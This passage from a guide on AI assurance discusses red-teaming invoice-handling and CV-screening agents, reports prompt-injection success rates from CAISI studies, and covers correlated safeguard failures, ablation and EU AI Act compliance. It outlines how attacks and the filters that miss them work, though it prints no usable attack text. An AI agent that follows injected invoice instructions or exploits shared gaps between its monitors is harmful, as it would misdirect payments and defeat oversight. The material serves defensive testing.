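*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then held a red-teaming exercise, in which people act as attackers to find weaknesses. They developed new attacks on some of the benchmark's office tasks and tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

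The testers had held back those tasks, so they hadn't simply tailored the attacks to the test. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments. A real attacker may therefore not need detailed knowledge of the company's system.

CAISI also repeated attacks with five harmful goals, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If attempts had been independent and each had a 57% chance of success for every goal, 25 attempts would almost always have produced at least one success, so some goals must have been much harder than others. The average also doesn't show differences in harm, since one goal was to send an innocuous email and another was to steal files and demand a ransom. The invoice team should therefore report "money reaches an unregistered account" separately from "the draft has the wrong due date".

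Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now far behind the best models, so the 81% is mainly of historical interest, but newer models still have the same weakness to some degree. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from about a year later, covers more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, but the number of successes varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't always safer. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A team with a limited budget might therefore develop attacks on a robust model first, then try them on its own model.

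In the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 described earlier, attackers that learned also succeeded far more often than known attacks, though in different scenarios. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection did not hold once researchers adapted attacks to them.

For the invoice agent, a red-team exercise could work like this:

1. The team chooses a harmful goal, such as getting one euro to an unregistered account.
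2. The attackers receive a description of the controls and can see which attempts fail.
3. They develop attacks on half of the test invoices.
4. Someone else emails the finished attacks to the test inbox, using the other half and repeating each attack several times.
5. The report gives the successes for each goal, the number of attempts and the hours spent, and lists what nobody tested.

In the fourth step, testers send each attack through the same filters as a real invoice. OWASP warns that resistance to a single message doesn't predict resistance over a long exchange, so some attacks should develop over several emails. It also recommends testing whether urgency or fatigue can lead approvers to accept a bad request. The planted errors described earlier can help measure this.

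An attack that succeeds may still be tolerable if the company detects it quickly. If an alert arrives after 20 minutes and a clerk cancels the payment during its two-hour hold, no money leaves. The team can count on this only after a real clerk has responded in time during a test. If two testers find nothing in three days, their result is evidence about attackers with similar skill and time, but not about a criminal group that works on one company for months.

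### Why miss rates don't multiply

If a company runs two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, it might expect only 1% to get past both. The correct calculation is:

Pr(both miss) = Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses, given that A missed)

If filters A and B each miss 10% of attacks, both will miss the same attack 1% of the time only if B does as well on the attacks A missed as on the others. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the joint miss rate is 10%, and B adds nothing. Between these cases, the joint rate is 1% + 9% × φ, where φ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.3 would raise it to 3.7%, nearly four times the rate obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

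Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several independently written versions of a program and follow the majority, on the assumption that the versions won't make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven programmers wrote versions from the same requirements, and each version was run on a million tests. Many failed in the same way on the same input, and Ganssle quotes the researchers' conclusion that the assumption of independence "does not hold" for the problem they studied.

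Language models from different companies can also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models had more correlated errors. The pattern also appeared among 20 models that assessed CVs, so the screening team shouldn't assume that a second model will catch the first one's errors. When two yes-or-no detectors are both wrong, however, they always give the same answer, so for these the team should check how often both are wrong.

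Filters can also fail together because of the input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of Telugu written in another script. If the input filter can't parse it, the output filter probably can't either, and miss rates from English tests won't reveal the problem. Two invoice filters could also share a weakness if both use the same program to extract text from PDF files. Multiplying miss rates is still a useful start, according to the book, because it shows which attacks face only one control and which face none.

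To measure how much the two filters' misses overlap, the team has to send every test attack to both filters and record both results, because in normal use the second filter never receives what the first one blocks. If each filter misses 100 of 1,000 attacks, and 40 of those attacks get past both, the joint miss rate is 4%.

Attacking each filter separately and comparing their weak spots isn't enough to show how many attacks will get through a deployed system. The system sends each prompt through all its safeguards, so the number of successful attacks depends on how often the safeguards miss the same prompt. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes this from being weak against the same kinds of request. Two probes that read the same model at different depths had a correlation of 0.646 in their weaknesses by kind of request. That was only 0.026 above the study's null value,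 so the probes' similar design may explain little of the correlation.

Combining a detector with a fixed rule seems sensible, because the invoice's wording can't affect the account check. But there is little direct evidence on how often a detector and a rule fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which studies the question for agents' actions, notes that an earlier measurement of seven jailbreak defences included only one language-model judge and no hand-written rules. The company should therefore measure its own combination. For example, an invoice with a registered account and a false amount always passes the account check, so only the detector's result matters for that kind of attack.

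### Removing one control at a time

The team can find out what each control contributes by switching it off in a test copy and repeating the same attacks, a method known as ablation. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* compared six configurations this way. The test also needs legitimate invoices so that the team can see how much each control interferes with normal work.

The results for the invoice agent might look like this, with illustrative figures:

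| Controls switched on | Attacks that succeed, out of 1,000 | Honest invoices wrongly held, out of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 4 | 14 |
| All except the detector | 6 | 4 |
| All except the account check | 41 | 12 |
| All except the detector and the account check | 190 | 0 |

The detector is mainly a backup for the account check. Removing it while the account check is on lets through only two more attacks and spares ten honest suppliers a delay, but it stops 149 attacks when the account check is off. Its value therefore depends on how likely the account check is to fail, for instance because someone has misconfigured it. Two controls that catch the same attacks can each look useless while the other is on, so the team should remove controls in pairs as well as one at a time.

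The legitimate invoices in the test should include some that could be mistaken for attacks. A supplier may write "please disregard our previous invoice", which resembles an injected instruction, or may really have changed banks. A test with only routine invoices from regular suppliers would understate how much the detector disrupts legitimate work.

The estimated rate of wrongly held invoices is also uncertain when the test is small. If the system wrongly holds two of 500 honest invoices, it meets the limit the team set earlier, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4%. At 2,000 invoices a month, that could mean about two to 29 delayed payments. The team should also count the tasks that the agent completes correctly, because an agent that never triggers a refusal may still draft the wrong amount.

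### Covering the whole system

Teams can easily spend all their time on prompt injection and neglect the servers and data. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (November 2025) provides repeatable tests for four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data. For the screening model, these could cover a hidden instruction in a CV, a synonym that shouldn't change the score, an attempt to download the weights, and an edit to an approved training set. Each test has an identifier that makes it easy to cite in a report, such as AITG-APP-02 for indirect prompt injection.

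OWASP designed the guide to cover bias, false statements and drift as well as security. Tests for leaked training data, such as those using the planted records described earlier, therefore belong in the same plan as penetration tests. The company can take its requirements from OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* and use the guide to test them. For the rented invoice model, the team can run the application tests itself but will need evidence from the supplier about the training data.

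Whenever the team stops testing, it should record what it has not tested. *AI security testing* treats an untested threat as a finding. The statement "We did not test invoices in Arabic" is more useful to the finance manager than a report that doesn't mention Arabic.

### Testing again after each change

Regression tests repeat earlier tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The team should add one for every fault it finds, so that a later update can't bring the fault back unnoticed. Some of these tests can run automatically each time a programmer changes the code. NIST (2016) describes automated checks that compare a control's desired state with its actual state. For example, a program could compare the agent's live permissions with the approved list every night and raise an alert if they differ.

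Tests with a language model take more time and money, so the team has to decide which changes justify them. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void a claim about an agent, changes that call for partial retesting and changes with no effect on it. For the invoice agent, the team might decide:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New model version | Repeated attacks, honest invoices and a new red-team exercise |
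| New tool or wider permission | Permission cases, the search for paths around the gateway, and attacks aimed at the new tool |
| New detector threshold | Repeated attacks and honest invoices |
| New payment limit | Amounts on both sides of the limit |
| Spelling correction on the clerk's screen | Automated checks only |

The team also needs enough trials to notice a change. If two of 100 attacks succeeded against the old model and six of 100 succeed against the new one, chance could easily explain the threefold difference. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.6% to 7.0% for the old model and 2.8% to 12.5% for the new one. If the rates were the same over 1,000 trials per model, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

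A system that fails seriously shouldn't pass because its average score is good. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, an agent that fails a safety minimum doesn't get a Profile, however well it does on average. The invoice team could likewise refuse to release any version that pays an unregistered account even once, while accepting small changes in how often it misreads a due date.

Regression tests become easier to pass over time without the system becoming safer, because programmers fix the exact faults being tested and developers may train new models to resist published attacks. In CAISI's tests, the attack success rate rose from 11% with old attacks to 81% with new ones, so results from an old set may be a poor guide to how a system handles new attacks. The team should keep the old tests to catch faults that return, and add new attacks before each major release.

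### Test settings and live settings

A perfect test result doesn't show that the controls work in the live system if that system has different settings. OWASP recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. A developer can easily introduce a difference by turning off the detector in the live system because it is slow, or by giving the test agent a credential that can't reach real supplier records. Attacks that fail in the test because the agent lacks access might succeed in production.

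The team can reduce the differences between the test and production systems by generating both sets of settings from the same file and comparing their hashes before each release. Some differences have to remain, because a red team shouldn't send real money during a test. The test report should list these differences and explain how each one might affect the results.

A few harmless tests can run in the live system. Once a month, the finance manager could send the agent a one-cent invoice payable to an account that the company owns but has left out of the supplier register. The agent should refuse to draft the payment, and the refusal should appear in the log. If the control fails, one cent moves between the company's own accounts, and the team learns about the fault before a fraudster exploits it.

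## Linking system evidence to organisational policy

When the agent refuses the finance manager's one-cent invoice, the log entry shows only that one rule worked in one system on one day. The directors want to know whether the agent follows their payments policy, and a regulator may want to know whether the company obeys the law. Someone therefore has to connect the log entry to the policy and the policy to the law.

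### From a law down to one control

The EU AI Act treats systems that filter job applications, such as the applicant-screening model, as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter how they work. Their safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures against tampering with training data. Article 15 doesn't specify these measures, but Europe's standards bodies are working on them in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft cybersecurity standard for AI systems. The company then has to turn the requirement into controls its staff can build and test.

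| Level | What it contributes | Who is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | High-risk systems need measures against data poisoning | EU legislators |
| Standard | Ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning | CEN-CENELEC |
| Company policy | "Only approved records may train a model that affects people" | Directors |
| Common control | The login service confirms who entered each hiring outcome | Central IT team |
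| System-specific control | The storage system rejects edits to an approved training set | Screening team |
| Evidence | The log of a tester's rejected edit | Tester |

At each level, the team should check whether the lower rows are enough to satisfy the one above. In this case they aren't, because the test shows only that nobody can edit a training set after approval. A recruiter with a valid login could have recorded false outcomes before then. The team also needs to compare the recorded outcomes with personnel records before it can claim that the system follows the policy.

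### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is separate from its 2018 framework for information systems. It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the screening model, the directors might decide who can switch it off (govern), and the team might list the people it could harm (map). The team might then compare selection rates between groups (measure) and pause automatic rejections if the gap is too large (manage).

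The framework gives a company a sensible order of work and a shared vocabulary. But Hsu and colleagues point out that it has no metric, threshold or benchmark, and no concept of an agent's autonomy or permitted actions. Two companies could both follow it, yet one could pause at a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 and the other only at 0.5.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. *Information technology*, iTeh Standards' summary of the standard, covers impact assessments, staff competence, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, explains that organisations also have to choose appropriate controls from an annex. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which they cannot do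 with NIST's framework.

That certificate doesn't establish compliance with the AI Act, as the certification company DQS acknowledges. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a separate European standard.

### What Article 15 requires, and when

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. It sets no figures, but the provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The company is probably the provider of the screening model, because it developed the model and runs it under its own name. Its recruiters should therefore receive instructions that include the model's error rates.

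High-risk systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can include a backup or fail-safe plan. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. The screening model could have this problem, because its training data covers only interviewed applicants and so leaves out good ones it wrongly rejected. Interviewing a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants would give the team some evidence of such mistakes.

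The article covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs, but the terms overlap. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. argue that both require resilience against disruptions to performance, and they find shortcomings in the provisions. A damaged PDF and a hidden instruction could produce the same wrong score, so the team should test for both instead of deciding which legal term applies.

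These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk rules would have taken effect, and postponed them:

- The rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027.
- The rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, listed in Annex I, apply from 2 August 2028.

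If a private company's system is already in use when these rules start to apply, it comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The screening model gets new training data after every hiring round, and it isn't obvious when retraining counts as a significant design change, so the company would be unwise to rely on this exemption.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. If the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a system that meets it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then have to prove that the system breaks the rules the standard covers, whereas otherwise the provider would have to prove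 that it complies.

So far only one standard has this status under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, on quality management systems, and Digital Policy Alert reports that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17, which covers providers' quality management, so it doesn't give the screening model a presumption of conformity with Article 15.

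Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development. The cybersecurity draft covers five kinds of threat: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It also has clauses on when to test, what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, and what counts as a pass. Only about a page of its measures covers generative AI specifically, so a team with a language model will probably also need a more detailed source on prompt injection. The draft is useful for planning, but CEN-CENELEC could still change it.

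A high-risk system also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That law covers digital products that companies put on the market, so this route is more useful to a software vendor than to a company that built its screening model for its own use.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* also affects fairness tests. To compare selection rates by ethnicity, the screening team needs data that EU privacy law specially protects. Providers may use such data to find and correct bias in high-risk systems only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict and document access, prevent other parties from obtaining the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The team can turn each condition into a system requirement and test it.

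The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so its chain starts with the company's own policy. US banks are in a similar position because federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from their model risk guidance in April 2026. Hsu and colleagues report that banks have to rely on their broader risk-management practices instead.

### Why a certificate doesn't prove that a system is safe

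ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard, sets rules for certifiers of an organisation's management system (ISO/IEC, 2025). Suppose the company's written procedure requires a review of its agents' permissions every quarter, and an auditor finds four signed reviews from the past year. The company has followed its procedure. But if someone had, the day after the last review, given the invoice agent permission to edit the supplier register, the agent would be unsafe even though the certificate was still valid.

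A certificate also has a scope, which may leave out the system that a customer cares about. Even a system within the scope may get little attention. Suppose a company has 30 AI systems, one of which has a serious fault. If the auditor picks five at random for a closer look, the chance of picking the faulty one is 5/30, or about 17%. Even if the auditor does pick it, they might read its records without trying to attack it.

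ISO/IEC also provide for surveillance between full audits, and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. These measures make it harder for a company to write good procedures and then ignore them, so a certificate is reasonable evidence that somebody is responsible for finding and correcting faults. The customer still needs a test of the invoice agent to find out whether it can pay an unregistered account.

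### Dividing duties between suppliers and users

An organisation may also rely on controls that another company runs. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (2025) is a catalogue that assigns controls to the parties in an AI supply chain. These include cloud providers, model providers, companies that connect models to data and tools, application builders and customers. One company can have several of these roles. For the invoice agent, the imaginary company builds the application and also uses it, so the duties might divide like this:

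| Subject | Model supplier | Company as builder | Company as user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Checks it for poisoning | Asks for evidence of the checks | Nothing |
| Prompt injection | Trains the model to resist it | Limits the agent's tools and checks each call | Clerks report suspicious invoices |
| Access | Keeps customers' data apart | Gives the agent its own credential | Managers decide who may use the agent |
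| Logs | Reports the model version with each answer | Records tool calls and approvals | Someone reviews the alerts |
| Model changes | Gives notice | Repeats the tests | The finance manager decides whether to resume |

These entries are illustrative. Almost every row assigns work to more than one party, so the company should record each party's share and the evidence for it separately. If the contract only calls prompt injection a "shared responsibility", the supplier may assume the company filters invoices while the company assumes the model can handle them.

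The AI Act will require such agreements for high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and its suppliers must specify in writing what information, technical access and help the provider will get. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not cover general-purpose AI models, so if the screening team built on a model that anyone can download, it may need a written agreement with a publisher it has never dealt with.

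Suppose the company had instead adapted a vendor's ordinary office assistant to screen CVs. It would then become the provider of a high-risk system, and the vendor would have to give the company technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so the company should read the vendor's terms before adapting the product.

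### From a test result up to a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each step. A good one also records the remaining doubts. Safety engineers have long used assurance cases for systems like railways and nuclear plants.

For the invoice agent, the claim might be that, in its approved configuration, the agent sends money only to accounts that belong to the company's suppliers. The argument is that the accounting system pays only registered accounts, the agent has no other way to send money, the register is correct, and the live system matches the tested one.

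| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The accounting system pays only registered accounts | Refused test payments, including the monthly one-cent invoice | Refunds may use different code |
| The agent has no other way to send money | A list of every credential that can release money, with its owner; a refused direct request from the agent's server | Someone may have added a tool since the team made the list |
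| The accounts in the register belong to suppliers | Change history and records of confirmation calls | A clerk may have called the number on a fraudster's invoice |
| The live settings match the tested ones | A nightly comparison of hashes | Someone could change a setting and restore it between comparisons |

The team can respond to a doubt about refunds by testing them, by excluding them from the claim and blocking the agent from making them, or by asking a named manager to accept the risk. If it does nothing, the claim is stronger than the evidence. Someone outside the team should also add to the list of doubts, because the people who built the agent may miss ways to defeat it.

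Small doubts can add up. If every step is necessary and dᵢ is the probability that step i is false, then:

Pr(all the steps hold) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)

If each step carries a 5% doubt, the argument might have only an 80% chance of holding, even though every step looks fairly secure. The 5% would be a judgement, but the calculation shows why a shorter argument is often better. A rule in the accounting system that covers every type of payment would remove the doubt about refunds and make the argument easier to check.

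This case also doesn't show that each payment is for the right amount or that the goods arrived. The company needs separate arguments for both points before it can claim to meet the policy "no payment without authority".

### Three levels of assurance

Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile describes an agent's operating boundary. It has three levels of assurance, which depend on who produced the evidence and how.

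| Level | What happens | What the company can claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Asserted | Software compiles the company's documents and settings, and a named owner signs the result; nobody runs a test | "This is what we believe we have deployed" |
| 2, Validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | No critical control failed under the tested conditions |
| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report | The same, with tests by an outsider |

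Each part of the Profile can have a different level. The invoice company might have tested its approvers with planted errors (level 2 for autonomy), hired an assessor to check that the agent stops at unfamiliar invoices (level 3 for operating domain), and tested the agent's permissions itself (level 2 for actions). If it has only listed the other safeguards, its control envelope is at level 1. The headline level is the lowest of the four:

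min{2, 3, 2, 1} = 1

Under the rule, the company can't advertise a level 3 agent based on one good assessment. The company can also use the rule to decide where to spend money, since testing the control envelope would raise the headline level from 1 to 2, while paying the assessor to verify the permissions would leave it at 1. The Profile still lists all four levels, so a bank that cares mainly about the operating domain can see that an outsider tested it.

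However, the minimum doesn't account for doubts that add up across the four parts. An agent at level 2 on all four has four sets of tests that could each have missed something. The level also describes the kind of evidence, so two level 3 agents can have very different safeguards. To compare companies, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark in which an assessor runs agents in the same environment on hidden scenarios that change over time. A good result wouldn't raise an agent's level, because the shared environment differs from the one the agent works in.

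### Inheriting controls from a platform

Large companies often build agents on a shared platform. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one platform. Testing the same login, logging and permission controls again for every agent would waste effort and could miss faults in the platform, such as a credential template that gives every agent too much access.

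They therefore propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do. The platform must enforce the ceiling in software, keep a controlled list of tools, separate data that different sessions may see, and record each session's permissions in a form that nobody can change. Each agent still has its own Profile, which refers to a particular version of the baseline and inherits that version's controls.

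Suppose the imaginary company runs 40 agents on a platform and claims that none of them can release money. An independent assessor could verify the platform once at level 3, while low-risk agents on it stay at level 1. The company would then reserve its detailed testing for agents such as the one that handles invoices. The baseline covers only containment, so it wouldn't show whether any agent reads invoices correctly.

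The platform's claim covers every session of every agent, so a single counterexample disproves it. If a tester gets the travel-expenses agent to release one euro, the invoice agent's Profile also becomes void, even if nobody has attacked that agent, because both Profiles depended on the same claim. The other 39 agents may still be safe, but the company can't use the platform's claim as evidence of that. It could keep the invoice agent running if controls outside the platform, such as the accounting system's own rules, provide enough protection. It would have to write a new claim based on those controls.

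Hsu and colleagues want platforms to record which agents depend on which components, because voiding 40 Profiles for every small update would make the scheme unworkable. Updating a currency converter would void only the Profiles that rely on it. A breach of the ceiling or a material change to the platform's foundations would void them all. This concentrates risk, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to attack-test a large number of platform agents.

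### Two ways to divide assurance into layers

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) starts with laws and becomes more specific through standards, assessment procedures, and tools and metrics, ending with certification. Governments and international organisations are responsible for the laws, and developers and auditors for the certification. The framework helps to find missing steps. For example, a law may require a fairness assessment without specifying a method, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

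Agarwal and Nene apply the framework to fairness, where India already has a standard with procedures for assessing and rating systems. They also apply it to the reporting of AI incidents, where most countries lacked legal duties, common categories, procedures and certification. Applying the framework to Article 15 shows that the article doesn't yet apply and that the cybersecurity standard is still in draft. Procedures exist for parts of the task, such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 for the robustness of neural networks. A certificate of full compliance would therefore be premature.

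Hsu and colleagues divide assurance by the thing that someone is checking:

| Layer | Evidence for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- |
| Model or product | The supplier's attack tests |
| Institution | The company's risk policy and audits |
| Deployment | Tests of this agent with its own tools, credentials and settings |
| Identity and authority | Proof that the program making a request is this agent |
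| Runtime control | The gateway's decision on one payment |

Both the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 belong to the institution layer in this scheme. Agarwal and Nene deliberately leave out a company's internal policies, so their framework doesn't extend to a particular credential or payment. Hsu and colleagues' scheme does, but it gives less detail on how a legal duty becomes an agreed test. Agarwal and Nene's framework would therefore be more useful to a regulator looking for missing standards, and Hsu and colleagues' to the invoice team. The company can use both, but good evidence in one layer doesn't replace evidence in another.

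### When a link breaks

Suppose the company's policy gives the invoice agent read-only access to the supplier register, but the agent's credential also allows it to write. An assessor who reads only the policy would miss this. A Profile notes the source of each important fact, such as a measurement, a live setting, a document or an owner's statement. A level 1 Profile would therefore record the conflict between the policy and the setting, and a level 2 test would try to change a record. The team should remove the write permission, repeat the test, and search the register's history for changes by the agent. If the agent changed an account, someone has to check the payments to that account. Rewriting the policy to allow write access would remove the conflict but leave the risk in place.

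A failure in a shared control can be harder to see from inside one system. Suppose a fault in the company's login service lets one employee sign in as another. The payment software would still require two different names above €10,000 and would pass every test of that rule, although one person could supply both approvals. The screening model's records of who entered each hiring outcome would also be unreliable. The central team therefore needs a list of every system that relies on the login service. Until it fixes the fault, the accounts department could confirm large payments by phone, and the screening team could stop importing new outcomes. Afterwards, both teams have to review what happened while the fault existed, because approvals and records from that period may still be false.

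A supplier's change affects only some of the evidence. If the supplier replaces the invoice agent's model, the old attack success rates and acceptance tests no longer describe the system. The accounting system's refusal to pay unregistered accounts doesn't depend on the model, so that evidence is still valid. In a similar example from Hsu and colleagues, a new model version suspends a bank agent's Profile until someone retests it, and the bank's governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day. During a retest, the invoice company could fall back on its clerks if it has learned of the change from the supplier or its own logs.

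### Do these schemes reward paperwork?

Critics can reasonably object that a company might spend more effort describing controls than improving them. A level 1 Profile requires no tests, and software can generate much of it. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that companies and vendors have an incentive to classify their own agents favourably. A company could also build an impressive assurance case around tests it already knows it will pass.

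Higher levels require tests that the agent can fail, and level 3 requires an independent assessor to run them. The assessor might try the agent's credential instead of accepting a policy document. But if the company chooses and pays the assessor, the assessor may be reluctant to report a failure for fear of losing a customer. Hsu and colleagues haven't settled what qualifies an assessor, how to handle conflicts of interest, or whether a central registry should check a sample of Profiles. For now, a buyer should ask who chose the tests and whether the assessor was free to report a failure.

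Expiry dates help limit reliance on old evidence. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a claim lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. They also suggest revoking a Profile automatically unless someone renews it with fresh information. An owner could still renew the claim each month without checking anything, but the company can prevent this by refusing any renewal that has no new test record.

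A list of changes that void a claim is harder to treat as a formality, especially if software checks the live system against it. A new tool, a credential with broader access or a missing control would then suspend the claim without anyone having to admit a mistake. The list can still omit something important. For example, the invoice team might list model changes but forget changes to the program that extracts text from PDFs, even though a new version could expose hidden text to the model.

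There isn't yet evidence that agents with better Profiles cause fewer incidents. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open research question and plan to stop producing level 1 Profiles if they prove expensive or useless for making decisions. They count level 2 as successful if it produces findings that surprise the companies, such as a control that exists only in the documents. The imaginary company could apply the same standard by recording what each assessment led it to change. If a year of assessments hasn't led anyone to remove a permission, repair a control or narrow a claim, the company should plant a harmless fault in a test copy and see whether the next assessment finds it.
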